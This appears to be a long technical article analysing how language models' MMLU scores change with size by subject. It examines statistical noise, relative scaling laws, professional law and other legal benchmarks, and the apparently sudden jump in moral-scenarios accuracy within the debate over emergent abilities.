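Medicine, gastronomy, and art and culture were also among the slowest to improve. The exact order is unreliable because some topics have few questions and there was only one training run per size. Still, history ranking ahead of science matches the Llama results between 1B and 8B. Rotaru also warns against extending the trend lines to larger models. At 19.6 points per tenfold increase in parameters, the overall score would pass 100%, which is impossible, at a little under 400 billion parameters.

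History may improve faster than science at these sizes partly because its facts turn up more often in the training text. In *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), researchers asked models from four families for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from broad to very narrow. Within each family, factual recall rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of parameters. It also rose with the frequency of the topic. If this carries over to exam subjects, small models would do well on widely discussed subjects first, and rarely discussed ones would require larger models. Frequency is probably not the whole explanation, since school mathematics is a common topic and still improves late under direct answering.

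### How much of a ranking is noise

Chance errors are larger in subjects with few questions. For a subject with n questions and a true accuracy of p, the typical error, called the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). Some examples, for a true accuracy of 50%:

| Subject | Questions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract algebra, global facts, medical genetics | 100 | 5.0 points |
| High school government | 193 | 3.6 points |
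| High school mathematics | 270 | 3.0 points |
| High school psychology | 545 | 2.1 points |
| Professional psychology | 612 | 2.0 points |

The error shrinks as accuracy moves away from 50%. At 96% in government it is only 1.4 points.

A gain is the difference between two scores, so it has the errors of both. The 20-point gain on global facts has a standard error of about 7 points, and the 18-point gain on government has one of about 3. These figures treat the two models' scores as independent, but the models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones right, so the real errors are probably somewhat smaller. The 2-point lead of global facts is still well within the error. In log-odds, government gained 1.9 and global facts 0.8. That difference is about twice its standard error, so government's advantage on this measure is probably real. Its exact size is uncertain because it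 depends on few questions. Llama 70B got only about 8 of the 193 government questions wrong, compared with about 42 for Llama 8B.

Subjects with few questions are also more likely to top a ranking by chance, because their scores vary more. About a quarter of the subjects (15 of 56) have 112 questions or fewer, but they include five of the eight with the largest point gains between Llama 8B and 70B: medical genetics, abstract algebra, college physics, machine learning and high school computer science. Medical genetics scored 63% at both 3B and 8B and 94% at 70B, and some of that gain could be luck. Elementary mathematics also gained 31 points, but on 378 questions, which is much better evidence of a real improvement.

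Other problems affect every subject at once and would not go away with more questions:

- The Llama ladder mixes releases. Meta published the 1B and 3B models as Llama 3.2, after the first 8B and 70B models, and trained them differently, so the differences between neighbouring models are not purely effects of size.
- All the models in the three ladders had further training after pre-training, and developers don't necessarily give every size the same further training.
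- The one-letter prompt may have handicapped the small models. Yang and colleagues report an overall 60.3% for Llama 8B and 81.1% for Llama 70B, a gap of 21 points. Meta's own figures for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 models, with five worked examples in the prompt, are 69.4% and 83.6%, a gap of 14. If the same models are behind both sets of figures, about a third of the apparent effect of size comes from the way the question was put.

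The third problem probably inflates the gains in all subjects, but it need not do so equally.

### Do the gaps between fields close?

Instead of asking which subject gains most, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, ask whether the gap between two fields narrows as training compute grows. They start from the usual assumption that loss falls as a power of compute F:

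E(F) = αF^(−β)

Here α sets the starting level and β the speed of improvement. The ratio of one field's loss to that of a reference field is then also a power of compute:

G(F) = E_field(F) / E_reference(F) = γF^(Δβ)

γ measures the initial gap, and Δβ is the reference field's β minus the other field's β. If Δβ is negative, the other field is improving faster and the gap narrows. If it is positive, the gap widens, and if it is zero, the ratio stays the same. Held and colleagues interpret the sign only when Δβ is statistically significant.

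They trained 255 models, 85 on each of three collections of text, using between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations per model. At each compute budget they tried several ways of dividing it between parameters and tokens, as Hoffmann and colleagues had done, and used the best one. For MMLU they measured the loss on the full text of the right answer, including its letter. Scoring the letter alone gave slightly higher accuracy, but the loss then followed compute much less closely.

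With STEM as the reference, the other three fields all started with higher loss and moved closer to it:

| Training text | Humanities, gap to STEM | Social sciences, gap to STEM | Other, gap to STEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Pile (openly licensed text, much of it academic and legal) | 29% → 5% or less | 16% → 5% or less | 19% → 5% or less |
| DCLM (filtered web pages) | 21% → 12% | 8% → 2% | 4% → 0% |
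| Nemotron-CC (web pages plus rewritten text) | 21% → 4% | 9% → 0% | 8% → 0% |

In the humanities row of the last collection, the ratio of humanities loss to STEM loss fell from 1.21 to 1.04 while compute rose a hundredfold. That gives Δβ = ln(1.04/1.21) / ln(100) ≈ −0.033, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the ratio by about 7%. If the formula held indefinitely, humanities loss would match STEM loss at about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, and the ratio would then keep falling toward zero. Held and colleagues recommend treating such fits as empirical diagnostics and not as fundamental laws, which seems right.

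The same models improved on every regional variety of English, but the gap between US English and the Nigerian and Sri Lankan varieties widened with compute. Across ten varieties, those with more speakers online when the test texts were collected improved faster relative to US English, with a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84. Starting levels showed no clear link with the number of online speakers, so the amount of relevant training text seems to affect mainly how fast models improve.

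The MMLU result covers loss in four broad fields, not accuracy in single subjects, and its largest training runs used about 7,000 times less compute than Llama 3.1 8B. In larger models, the accuracy gap between STEM and the social sciences widened and then narrowed. Averaged over subjects, Llama 1B scored 31% in STEM and 36% in the social sciences, a gap of 4 points. The gap was 15 points at 8B, because accuracy in the social sciences had started to rise sharply first, and 11 points at 70B.

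Whether the gap between STEM and the social sciences narrowed from Llama 8B to Llama 70B depends on the measure. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 74.1% in STEM and from 67.0% to 84.8% in the social sciences, so the gap shrank from 15.5 to 10.7 percentage points. In log-odds, the gap barely changed, from 0.65 to 0.67. By the ratio of error rates, STEM fell further behind, because its error rate was 1.5 times that of the social sciences for Llama 8B and 1.7 times for Llama 70B.

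## Professional law: steady gains from a low start

Averages over a field can hide big differences between subjects that look closely related. MMLU has three law subjects. Professional law has questions in the style of the US bar exam on torts, criminal law, contracts, property and evidence. Jurisprudence is legal philosophy, and international law covers topics such as human rights, sovereignty and the use of force. In 2021 Gopher scored above 70% in both jurisprudence and international law but below 50% in professional law.

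Professional law also has by far the most questions of any MMLU subject, so even small gains in it mean something.

### The three law subjects in four model families

The table gives percent accuracy with direct answering, from the smallest model in each family to the largest.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Professional law | Jurisprudence | International law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.4, 1.4, 7.1, 280 | 26.7, 27.6, 28.5, 44.5 | 19.4, 21.3, 32.4, 71.3 | 35.5, 36.4, 27.3, 77.7 |
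| Llama 3 | 1, 3, 8, 70 | 32, 42, 49, 68 | 29, 53, 68, 84 | 50, 69, 70, 89 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 36, 40, 48, 54, 60 | 69, 72, 76, 81, 87 | 64, 75, 76, 79, 83 |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | 38, 54, 56 | 62, 80, 82 | 63, 79, 81 |

The Gopher scores come from Rae and colleagues, and the two smallest models in that row presumably have 417 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The other rows come from Yang and colleagues, with the Qwen sizes corrected as before.

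In the Gopher family, accuracy on professional law rose by only 1.8 points over a 17-fold increase in parameters, about what chance could produce, and reached 28.5% at 7.1 billion parameters. That score is about three standard errors above guessing, so the model had probably learned a little. Gopher itself scored 16 points higher. Jurisprudence and international law have only 108 and 121 questions, and their scores fluctuated among the three smaller models.

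In the newer families, professional law scores rise fairly steadily with model size. Between neighboring Llama models, they rose by 21, 16 and 20 points per tenfold increase in parameters. Jurisprudence gains slowed from 50 to 35 to 17 points, because the small models had already learned most of what the subject tests. Qwen's professional law score rose by about 18 points per tenfold increase. Gemma is the exception, gaining 16 points between 2B and 9B but only 2 between 9B and 27B, which is hardly more than chance error.

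Professional law started low and rose no faster than many other subjects, so it stayed near the bottom. It is tied for 12th from last among the 56 subjects for Llama 70B, and most of the subjects below it need calculation. For Qwen 32B, it is fourth from last, above only virology, college chemistry and global facts.

Step-by-step answering lowers professional law's rank among subjects, because it raises scores in mathematics and leaves law scores about the same. Llama 70B scored 68% in professional law when it answered directly and 66% when it wrote out its reasoning first, and the subject fell to fifth from last. Qwen 32B went from 60% to 58%, and Gemma 27B stayed at 56%. QwQ 32B, whose developers trained it specifically to reason at length, did benefit, with accuracy across the three law subjects combined rising by 10.5 points. Professional law makes up 87% of those questions.

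### Why the bar questions are harder

Hendrycks and colleagues print a bar question in which a man cannot sleep the night before his bar exam because his neighbor is having a party. He fires a gun through her living room window at the ceiling, intending only to damage the house. The bullet ricochets and kills a guest. Firing a gun in public is a misdemeanor in that jurisdiction, and the task is to choose the crime he is most likely guilty of in connection with the death.

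The answer is murder, because US criminal law generally treats extreme recklessness toward human life like an intent to kill. Each wrong option is tempting. Voluntary manslaughter covers killings in the heat of passion, and the man was angry. Involuntary manslaughter can cover a death that results from a minor offense, and the remark about the misdemeanor suggests this option. The man also committed the fourth crime, discharging a firearm, but that charge does not account for the death.

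The sample questions in the other two subjects are much more direct. The international law question asks whether a state may exempt itself from the definition of torture in a human rights treaty. The jurisprudence question asks which of four positions the philosopher John Rawls thought people were least likely to adopt in his thought experiment about choosing the rules of a society. Someone who has read a decent summary of Rawls can answer it without working out which facts matter.

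Length alone is a weak explanation for the low scores, although the bar questions are also very long. Hendrycks and colleagues found that, above 280 characters, models were if anything slightly more confident in the right answer as questions got longer. Llama 70B scored 94% on the high school US history questions, which often include long passages from historical documents.

Choosing between similar rules seems to be the bigger difficulty. Law varies by place and date, so a model trained on legal text from many countries and decades has learned many rules that do not apply to a given case. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) isolates the effect of dates by comparing cases under the newer version of a statute with cases under the older one. All nine model setups in the main comparison scored above 70% on new-law cases and below 25% on old-law cases.

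Newer models had the same weakness, and more reasoning did not reliably help. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 40.6% on old-law cases at its lowest effort setting and 32.9% at its highest. Some of the errors may occur because the models had not learned the repealed wording, which probably appears less often in training text.

Accuracy also varies by jurisdiction. In *LEXAM*, Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) collected questions from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich and found that models did better on international law and general legal topics than on Swiss law. This resembles the gap on MMLU between international law and the US bar questions. Models also did worse on exams in German than in English, so language may explain part of the gap on Swiss law.

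### Teaching a small model law in 2020

Hendrycks and colleagues tried to raise the professional law score by training RoBERTa-base, a 2019 model with 125 million parameters, on about 2,000 extra professional law questions. It then scored 32.8% on the test. When they first continued the model's general training on about 1.6 million summaries of court cases from Harvard Law School's library, and then trained it on the same questions, it scored 36.1%.

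Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that more relevant text can help but may not be enough to raise the performance of current models substantially. Practice questions could not close the gap, because fewer than 5,000 multistate bar exam questions were available, while a single American legal encyclopedia runs to 164 volumes. A model would have to learn the law from ordinary text during pre-training, as a student does from books. They were unsure whether larger models could do this, partly because people write far less about specialized fields than about everyday life.

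Later scores show that the limit came mostly from the model's small size and modest amount of training text. Gopher reached 44.5% without special legal training, Llama 8B reached 49%, and Llama 70B reached 68%. Even Qwen 1.5B, about twelve times the size of RoBERTa-base, matched the smaller model's 36% with general training alone.

However, the specialist training was more effective than it looked at the time, and it helped small models more than a large increase in size did. RoBERTa-base scored 36.1%, almost 8 points more than the 7.1-billion-parameter Gopher model, which was 57 times as large but saw only five worked examples per subject.

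The later gains also can't be credited to size alone. Llama's training text probably included far more court decisions and bar preparation material than the 2020 experiment used, and it may have included some of the test's own questions. So Hendrycks and colleagues were right that models would have to learn law during pre-training, but running out of text was a less serious problem than they feared.

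Specialist training can still help a small model. *LexRubric* (2026) compares 18 models on open-ended legal tasks, each graded against a detailed list of criteria. LegalOne-8B, the best of the law-specialized models, scored 65.14% and beat several general-purpose models. Most of the other specialized models trailed the leading general ones, probably because most were older and had less training.

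### Law scores in 2026

By 2026 the leading models had little room left to improve on multitask tests. On MMLU-Pro, Wang and colleagues' ten-option successor to MMLU, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 92.38% on September 1, 2026, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 91.59%, according to the testing company Vals AI. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because scores have saturated.

Those figures do not show whether law is still among the weakest subjects. Vals AI takes an unweighted average of 14 subjects, including law, so one weak subject lowers the overall score only slightly. If the other 13 subjects averaged 94%, Claude Fable 5.1 could have reached 92.38% overall with only about 71% in law.

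A newer law test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), tests models on 305 multiple-choice questions on which guessing would score 25%, as on MMLU. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90.5% right, and Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2 all scored above 85%. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, both from 2024, got roughly two thirds, close to Llama 70B's 68% on the US questions. The worst model, Command R, still got 57.7%.

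Accuracy also differed between areas of Colombian law, averaging 81% across models in labor law, 80% in tax law and 79% in civil law, but 71% in both procedural and administrative law. The ranking of models stayed much the same across areas, and the weaker models lost more accuracy in the harder ones. Strong models now answer law questions well, but scoring 90% on one country's law does not imply a similar score on another's.

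### How the number of options changes the score

Real legal problems do not come with four options, so it is useful that LEXAM varies the number of options without changing the underlying question. It does this with 385 questions, each containing five statements about the law, and the model has to work out which are correct. Since each statement can be true or false, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. The 32-option version shows the model all of them, while the 4-option version shows the right combination and three random wrong ones.

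| Percent correct | 4 options | 8 options | 16 options | 32 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6 | 51.6 | 45.2 | 35.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.9 | 48.6 | 40.4 | 33.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.0 | 42.3 | 33.2 | 26.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.6 | 36.1 | 28.9 | 16.0 |

All seven models in the experiment did worse each time the number of options increased. Fan and colleagues suspect that models rely on guessing and on misleading cues, and warn that standard multiple-choice tests may overstate models' abilities.

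The warning is fair, but independent errors on single statements would produce a similar drop. Suppose a model judges each statement correctly 81.3% of the time, makes its errors independently, and picks the option closest to its judgments. It gets all five statements right 0.813⁵ ≈ 36% of the time, so it scores 36% with 32 options, which cover every possible combination. With fewer options, it can misjudge a statement or two and still pick the right answer, because the combination that matches its judgments is often missing from the list. Its expected scores are about 71% with 4 options, 56% with 8 and 44% with 16. Gemini scored 69%, 52% and 45%.

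So Gemini's legal knowledge could be the same in all four columns. The four-option score measures how often partial knowledge is enough to find the right answer in a short list, while the 32-option score measures how often the model gets everything right, which is usually what a lawyer's client needs. The 32-option format also separates models better. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 were level with 4 options and 10 points apart with 32.

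Newer models do better on LEXAM but still miss nearly half the 16-option questions in its main set. GPT-5.2 scored 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 52.4%, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 26.1%.

### Written answers and legal practice

LEXAM also has 2,841 questions that require written answers, and Fan and colleagues used most of them for testing. They had three language models grade each answer against the professor's solution and kept the lowest of the three grades. To check this method, they asked three legal experts to grade 50 answers. For each expert, they compared the expert's grade and the automated grade with the average of the other two experts' grades. The automated grade was closer to that average for 34 to 37 of the 50 answers, depending on the expert.

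Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.0 out of 100 on these questions, Llama 3.3 70B scored 41.3, and Llama 3.1 405B scored 43.1. Most of the gain came between 8 and 70 billion parameters, although the 70B model belongs to a later release, which may explain part of the gain. Google's Gemma 3 12B also scored 41.3, with about 3% as many parameters as the largest Llama. Fan and colleagues suggest that its developers' focus on many languages may have helped. GPT-5 scored highest, at 70.2.

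Exams in India show a similar split between choosing an answer and writing one. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human scorers on all four multiple-choice exams, by an average of 7.6 to 25.3 marks. Gemma 3 27B fell short of them by 51.4 marks on the Delhi judiciary entrance exam.

On written papers, five graders qualified to file cases at India's Supreme Court compared Gemini's answers with human ones. All five gave Gemini a lower total over three papers, by 9 to 50 marks. It came closest on advocacy and ethics, where three of the five put it ahead. Most of the strong models in *LexRubric* also scored higher on judicial exam questions than on legal consultation, where a model has to work out what the client wants, sort the facts and give usable advice.

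Some routine legal tasks are hard for models in a different way. Dahl and Martínez (2026), in *Bye-bye, Bluebook?*, tested whether models can format citations according to the *Bluebook*, the manual of more than 500 pages that US lawyers and law students follow when they cite cases and statutes. The models received complete and accurate information about each source and only had to arrange it. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the official one exactly, including italics and small capitals but ignoring trailing periods and stray spaces.

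On 914 such tasks, six leading models averaged 42.6%. Claude Opus 5 did best with 51.3%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did worst with 22.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42.2% without reasoning and 47.5% with it. The same model scored 89.10% on MMLU-Pro in Vals AI's tests.

Typeface errors account for much of the shortfall. With reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol got 25.3% right in the style for law review articles, but 64.5% when Dahl and Martínez ignored typeface. More serious errors included naming the wrong court, reversing the parties, and inventing a published citation for an unpublished case.

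Dahl and Martínez also entered an AI model in the citation exams that five leading law reviews used in 2025 to choose student editors. They used OpenAI's o3, except at one school, where they used GPT-5 because OpenAI had retired o3. At four schools, the model scored below every student who won a place. At the fifth, it placed 44th of 85, one place above the cutoff, but scored well below the school's separate minimum for citation skills. OpenAI has since released stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which they used in the main test.

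Giving the models direct access to the rules raised accuracy on the main test to only 63.1%. Dahl and Martínez then had the models extract the parts of each citation, such as the parties, court and year, and wrote an ordinary program to apply the formatting rules. This combination raised accuracy by 32.4 points on average, and the best result was 85.5%.

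## Moral reasoning: a subject that climbs steadily and one that jumps late

Accuracy on professional law rose steadily with model size from a low start. On moral scenarios, the second-largest MMLU subject, which covers everyday actions, accuracy stayed close to chance across a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply. A related subject, moral disputes, has 346 questions on applied ethics, such as arguments about the death penalty or freedom of speech. Its scores rose with model size much as they did in other humanities subjects.

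The table gives percent accuracy with direct answering, from the smallest to the largest model in each family. The Llama, Qwen and Gemma scores come from Yang and colleagues, with the Qwen sizes corrected as before.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Moral disputes | Moral scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.4, 1.4, 7.1, 280 | 24.0, 28.9, 28.9, 66.8 | 24.7, 27.3, 24.1, 40.2 |
| Chinchilla | 70 | 77.5 | 36.5 |
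| Llama 3 | 1, 3, 8, 70 | 36, 50, 63, 83 | 30, 32, 35, 88 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 54, 59, 70, 74, 81 | 31, 28, 33, 65, 68 |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | 60, 73, 77 | 27, 34, 43 |

Llama's accuracy on moral disputes rose fairly evenly with size, by 29, 31 and 21 points per tenfold increase in parameters between successive models. Its accuracy on moral scenarios rose 5 points between 1B and 8B parameters, then 53 points between 8B and 70B. Moral scenarios went from 28 points behind moral disputes at 8B to 5 points ahead at 70B. The 53-point gain adds about 3.4 points to a pooled MMLU score.

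The jump in moral scenarios did not come at the same size in every model family. Qwen went from 33% at 7B to 65% at 14B, while Gemma had reached only 43% at 27B. Gopher scored 40.2% with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla scored 36.5%, even though it beat Gopher by almost 11 points in moral disputes. On 895 questions, the 3.7-point drop is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so chance could explain it. Chance is a less likely explanation for Chinchilla's failure to improve, because it did better than Gopher in most other subjects.

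### Two judgments in one answer

Each moral scenarios question contains two very short first-person stories, and the model has to decide in which of them the narrator does something clearly wrong by ordinary US moral standards as of 2020. The four options are both, only the first, only the second, or neither. In an example from *Let's Do a Thought Experiment* (Ma, Mishra and colleagues, 2023), the narrator drives very fast on a racetrack in the first story and very fast in the suburbs in the second, so the answer is only the second. The question writers kept only stories on which at least four out of five people agreed, so most adults in the US should find nearly all of the questions easy.

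A model has to get both stories right to earn the point. Suppose it judges a single story correctly with probability p, and that its two judgments are independent. It then gets the pair right with probability p². Guessing gets 50% of single stories and 25% of pairs, which is the usual chance level. Working backwards, the square root of a model's score gives the accuracy on single stories that the score implies:

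| Model | Score on pairs | Implied accuracy on single stories |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 35% | 59% |
| Llama 70B | 88% | 94% |
| Qwen 7B | 33% | 57% |
| Qwen 14B | 65% | 81% |
| Gemma 9B | 34% | 58% |
| Gemma 27B | 43% | 66% |

Pairing makes the jump look sharper, because a rise of 35 points on single stories becomes a rise of 53 points on pairs. But the jump would be there without pairing, since going from 59% to 94% on single stories is still a very large improvement for one step in size. In log-odds, the two rises are similar, with Llama gaining 2.6 on pairs and 2.3 on the implied single judgments.

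The formula holds even if some stories are harder than others, as long as the question writers paired them at random. It fails if one story affects the model's judgment of the other, or if the model judges both correctly and then picks the wrong letter. The second failure was common.

### One story at a time

Corey Morris, who had built a website for comparing open models' MMLU results, noticed that moral scenarios had the third-lowest accuracy of all the benchmark's subjects. In a September 2023 post, *MMLU's Moral Scenarios Benchmark Doesn't Measure What You Think it Measures*, Morris describes splitting each question in two, so that the model saw one story and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the narrator did something clearly wrong. Accuracy was 37% better than on the original questions.

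Some of this gain may come from guessing, which gets half of the single stories right but only a quarter of the pairs. Comparisons between models are more informative. On the original paired questions, Llama-2 13B, a Meta model from 2023, scored no better than guessing, and the 70B version did only a little better. On single stories, the 70B version narrowly beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Among models with 13 billion parameters, scores on the pairs did not predict scores on single stories. Firefly-ziya-13B, for example, scored below chance on the pairs but slightly higher on single stories than the 13B model that did best on the pairs.

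Morris then looked for the cause by changing one thing at a time for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Vicuna-13B, an open model. In one version, the question still contained both stories, but the model answered with short statements about each story instead of a letter. GPT-3.5 Turbo then matched its accuracy on single stories, and Vicuna-13B recovered 63% of the accuracy it had lost. When the models instead had to judge each story separately and then choose a letter, accuracy was slightly lower than with the short statements. So most of the difficulty came from translating two verdicts into a letter such as C, which has no meaning of its own. This is good evidence, although it covers only two models and Morris describes the investigation as exploratory.

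A large part of a jump in scores can come from skill with the answer format. Suppose a small model judges single stories correctly 85% of the time but translates its verdicts into the right letter on only 21% of questions and guesses on the rest. It would score 0.21 × 0.85² + 0.79 × 0.25, or about 35%. A larger model with the same moral judgment that always translates correctly would score 72%. The example is hypothetical, but it means that Llama 8B's 35% is compatible with decent judgment of single stories.

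Answering step by step lets a model do the translation in writing, and in Yang and colleagues' results it makes accuracy rise somewhat more evenly with model size. Qwen's scores become 22%, 42%, 48%, 68% and 73%, so its largest jump shrinks from 32 points to 20. Llama's become 19%, 30%, 43% and 81%, and its largest jump shrinks from 53 points to 38. The smallest model in each family did worse when it wrote out its reasoning, probably because it made mistakes along the way.

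The translation problem persisted in models released after 2023. Morris thought that it had gone away with GPT-4, but was later surprised to find a large accuracy gap between single and paired stories in Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite. The gap mostly disappeared in Gemini 2.5 Flash with its default reasoning on, but was still moderate with reasoning off.

### Further training and mixed releases

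Further training also has a large effect on this subject. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMLU Moral Scenarios* lists results for 77 open models from Hugging Face's leaderboard, and its companion page, *MMLU Moral Disputes*, covers 144. Both include models that different developers made by giving Llama-2 70B further training:

| Llama-2 70B with further training | Moral scenarios | Moral disputes |
|---|---|---|
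| GodziLLa2-70B | 63.1% | 75.4% |
| Llama-2-70b-instruct-v2 | 60.4% | 78.0% |
| Llama-2-70b-instruct | 59.3% | 77.7% |
| qCammel-70-x | 56.1% | 80.3% |
| llama2_70b_chat_uncensored | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| WizardLM-70B-V1.0 | 29.8% | 72.8% |

These six models have about the same number of parameters, but their scores differ by 33 points in moral scenarios and by less than 8 in moral disputes. The gap in moral scenarios is almost two thirds of Llama's jump between 8B and 70B. A 13-billion-parameter model, qCammel-13, scored 44.2% and beat two of the six. Models still seem to need some minimum size, since those with 70 million to 3 billion parameters near the middle of the list scored between 25% and 28%. Above that minimum, the kind of training matters at least as much as size.

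Differences between Llama releases are another possible cause. Yang and colleagues don't specify which of Meta's several 70B versions they used, and later versions had different instruction training. If the 70B model was a later release than the 8B model, some of the 53-point jump may come from training rather than size. Release differences are unlikely to explain the whole jump, though, because the Qwen models come from one generation and still jumped by 32 points.

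### Counterfactual prompts for a 540-billion-parameter model

Ma and colleagues tried to raise the score by changing only the prompt. They used Flan-PaLM 540B, an instruction-tuned Google model from 2022. It was almost eight times as large as Llama 70B, but got only 57.1% of moral scenarios right when it answered directly without examples. They reported 25% for GPT-3.

Asking Flan-PaLM to think step by step made it slightly worse, at 53.2%. Ma and colleagues suspected that its reasoning stuck too closely to the information given, so they designed a sequence of prompts that made it consider how changes to the story would affect the verdict:

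1. The model reads the two stories without the answer options and writes as many "what if" questions about them as it can.
2. It answers these questions and points out any moral conflicts.
3. It summarizes whether the narrator did something wrong in each story, and why.
4. It chooses the best of several such summaries.
5. It sees the answer options and picks one.

In one story, the narrator cut many children's hair last week. When the model answers step by step, it tends to reason only from what that sentence states. With the new prompts, it generated questions about why the narrator cut the hair and whether the children were happy with the result.

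The table gives accuracy for a single answer and for a majority vote over five answers. The right-hand columns show results for prompts that included five worked examples.

| Method | No examples | No examples, vote | Five examples | Five examples, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 57.1% | 54.0% | 68.0% | 64.3% |
| Step-by-step answering | 53.2% | 50.0% | 75.3% | 78.6% |
| Counterfactual prompts | 66.2% | 66.3% | 72.7% | 80.5% |

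Without examples, the counterfactual prompts scored 9 points higher than direct answering, about four times the standard error of the difference. With five examples, they scored 1.9 points higher than step-by-step answering with voting and 2.6 points lower without voting, and either gap could be chance. Ma and colleagues wrote out the reasoning in the examples by hand, and these examples helped more than the counterfactuals did. The experiment covers one model and one subject, so the prompts may not work as well elsewhere, but the model's score on moral scenarios ranged from 50% to 80% depending on the prompt.

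Ma and colleagues also point out that some of the stories in the questions leave out facts a reader would need to call the act clearly wrong or clearly fine. This may be why imagining the missing facts helps.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Moral scenarios looks like a clear example of an emergent ability, which Wei and colleagues defined in 2022 as one where a model performs at the level of guessing until a certain scale and then rises well above it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and translation from a few examples as typical cases. If abilities do arrive like this, tests on small models may be of little use for predicting what a larger one will do.

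Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many sudden abilities come from the way researchers keep score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains the mechanism with a simple model. Let a hidden skill z grow smoothly with scale s:

z = a log s + b

If the test gives credit only when z is above some threshold, the score jumps from 0 to 1 at one scale, even though the skill itself didn't change suddenly. Tests that require a long answer to match exactly have a similar effect. If a model gets each of five tokens right with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p⁵, so when p rises smoothly from 59% to 94%, the score goes from 7% to 73%. Schaeffer and colleagues replotted results with smoother measures, such as the probability of the correct token, and mostly found smooth curves. The p² in moral scenarios is a mild version of the same effect.

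Other researchers have since tested this explanation, in one case on MMLU itself. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examines copies of models saved at different points in training. Besides accuracy, it tracks the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others). Both change smoothly when a model's probabilities do. All three measures still turned sharply once the pre-training loss fell below a certain value. The paper therefore proposes defining an emergent ability by loss instead of size, as one that models with lower loss have and models with higher loss lack.

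This is a problem for the claim that smoother scoring always removes the jump, but it doesn't show what the models learned at the turning point. A model has to learn how the letters relate to the options before its knowledge can affect the probabilities of A, B, C and D. Measuring these probabilities more finely can't separate learning the format from learning the subject, so Morris's change of format is more informative for moral scenarios.

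*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, rejects Schaeffer and colleagues' conclusion more broadly. It points to tasks such as modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic symbols, where sharp rises remain. It also criticizes the score Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect sudden rises, which divides the total rise by the median rise between neighboring model sizes. For four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the score is 85 / 10 = 8.5, below the cutoff despite the 70-point jump at the end.

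The same formula gives Llama 3.4 in moral disputes and 19.3 in moral scenarios, so the score separates the two subjects. But it is very unstable with only four models. If Llama 8B had scored 33% in moral scenarios instead of 35%, the 19.3 would have been 29, and a 2-point change is hardly more than the chance error on 895 questions.

Luck in training may matter too. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small models to add numbers, repeating the training from different random starting points. The models fell into two clusters, those that had learned to handle longer numbers and those that had not. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any single token of the answer. Commercial developers usually publish one model per size, so if their models behave similarly, a jump between 8B and 70B could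 be partly due to chance differences between the two training runs.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern during training, with several continuous measures of a small model's text, including word length and vocabulary, changing abruptly at the same time. Schaeffer and colleagues had allowed that some real discontinuities might exist. By contrast, *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites Lu and colleagues, who attribute supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt.

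*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking whether a claimed jump persists with other metrics, subsets of the questions and prompts, and looking for a mechanism. The jump in moral scenarios persists in log-odds and in the implied accuracy on single stories. It depends partly on the prompt, since weak models do much better with one story at a time, and Morris's experiments offer a plausible mechanism. Llama's sudden rise in score is therefore real, but smaller models probably already had much of the underlying moral knowledge. The steady climb in moral disputes, where each option is a meaningful statement, fits this explanation.

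### A claimed ceiling in mathematics

A long flat stretch is easy to mistake for a limit. If Yang and colleagues had stopped at 8 billion parameters, they could have concluded that size doesn't help Llama with moral scenarios, just as results from the three smaller GPT-3 models suggested for MMLU as a whole. In *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, Javier Marín draws this kind of conclusion from the OPT and Pythia models, whose mathematics scores stayed at 19–20% while their loss fell. He advises that making these models larger than 1 to 2 billion parameters improves their scores on such tasks very little.

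The experiments date from January 2024 and used models that were already old. They covered 250 questions from college mathematics, high school mathematics and abstract algebra. Random guessing on that many questions would average 25% with a standard error of 2.7 points, so a score of 19–20% is about two standard errors below chance. If all the models almost always picked the same letter, they would get about the same score regardless of ability.

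The study's figures don't support well its interpretation of the falling loss as growing confidence in wrong answers. Loss fell from 3.1 to 2.1, but a model that gives each of the four letters a probability of 25% has a loss of 1.39. If the study measured loss on the answer letter, even the best model did worse than this, and gave the right letter a typical probability of only about 12%. The loss could have fallen because larger models had learned that a letter should come next, without learning any mathematics.

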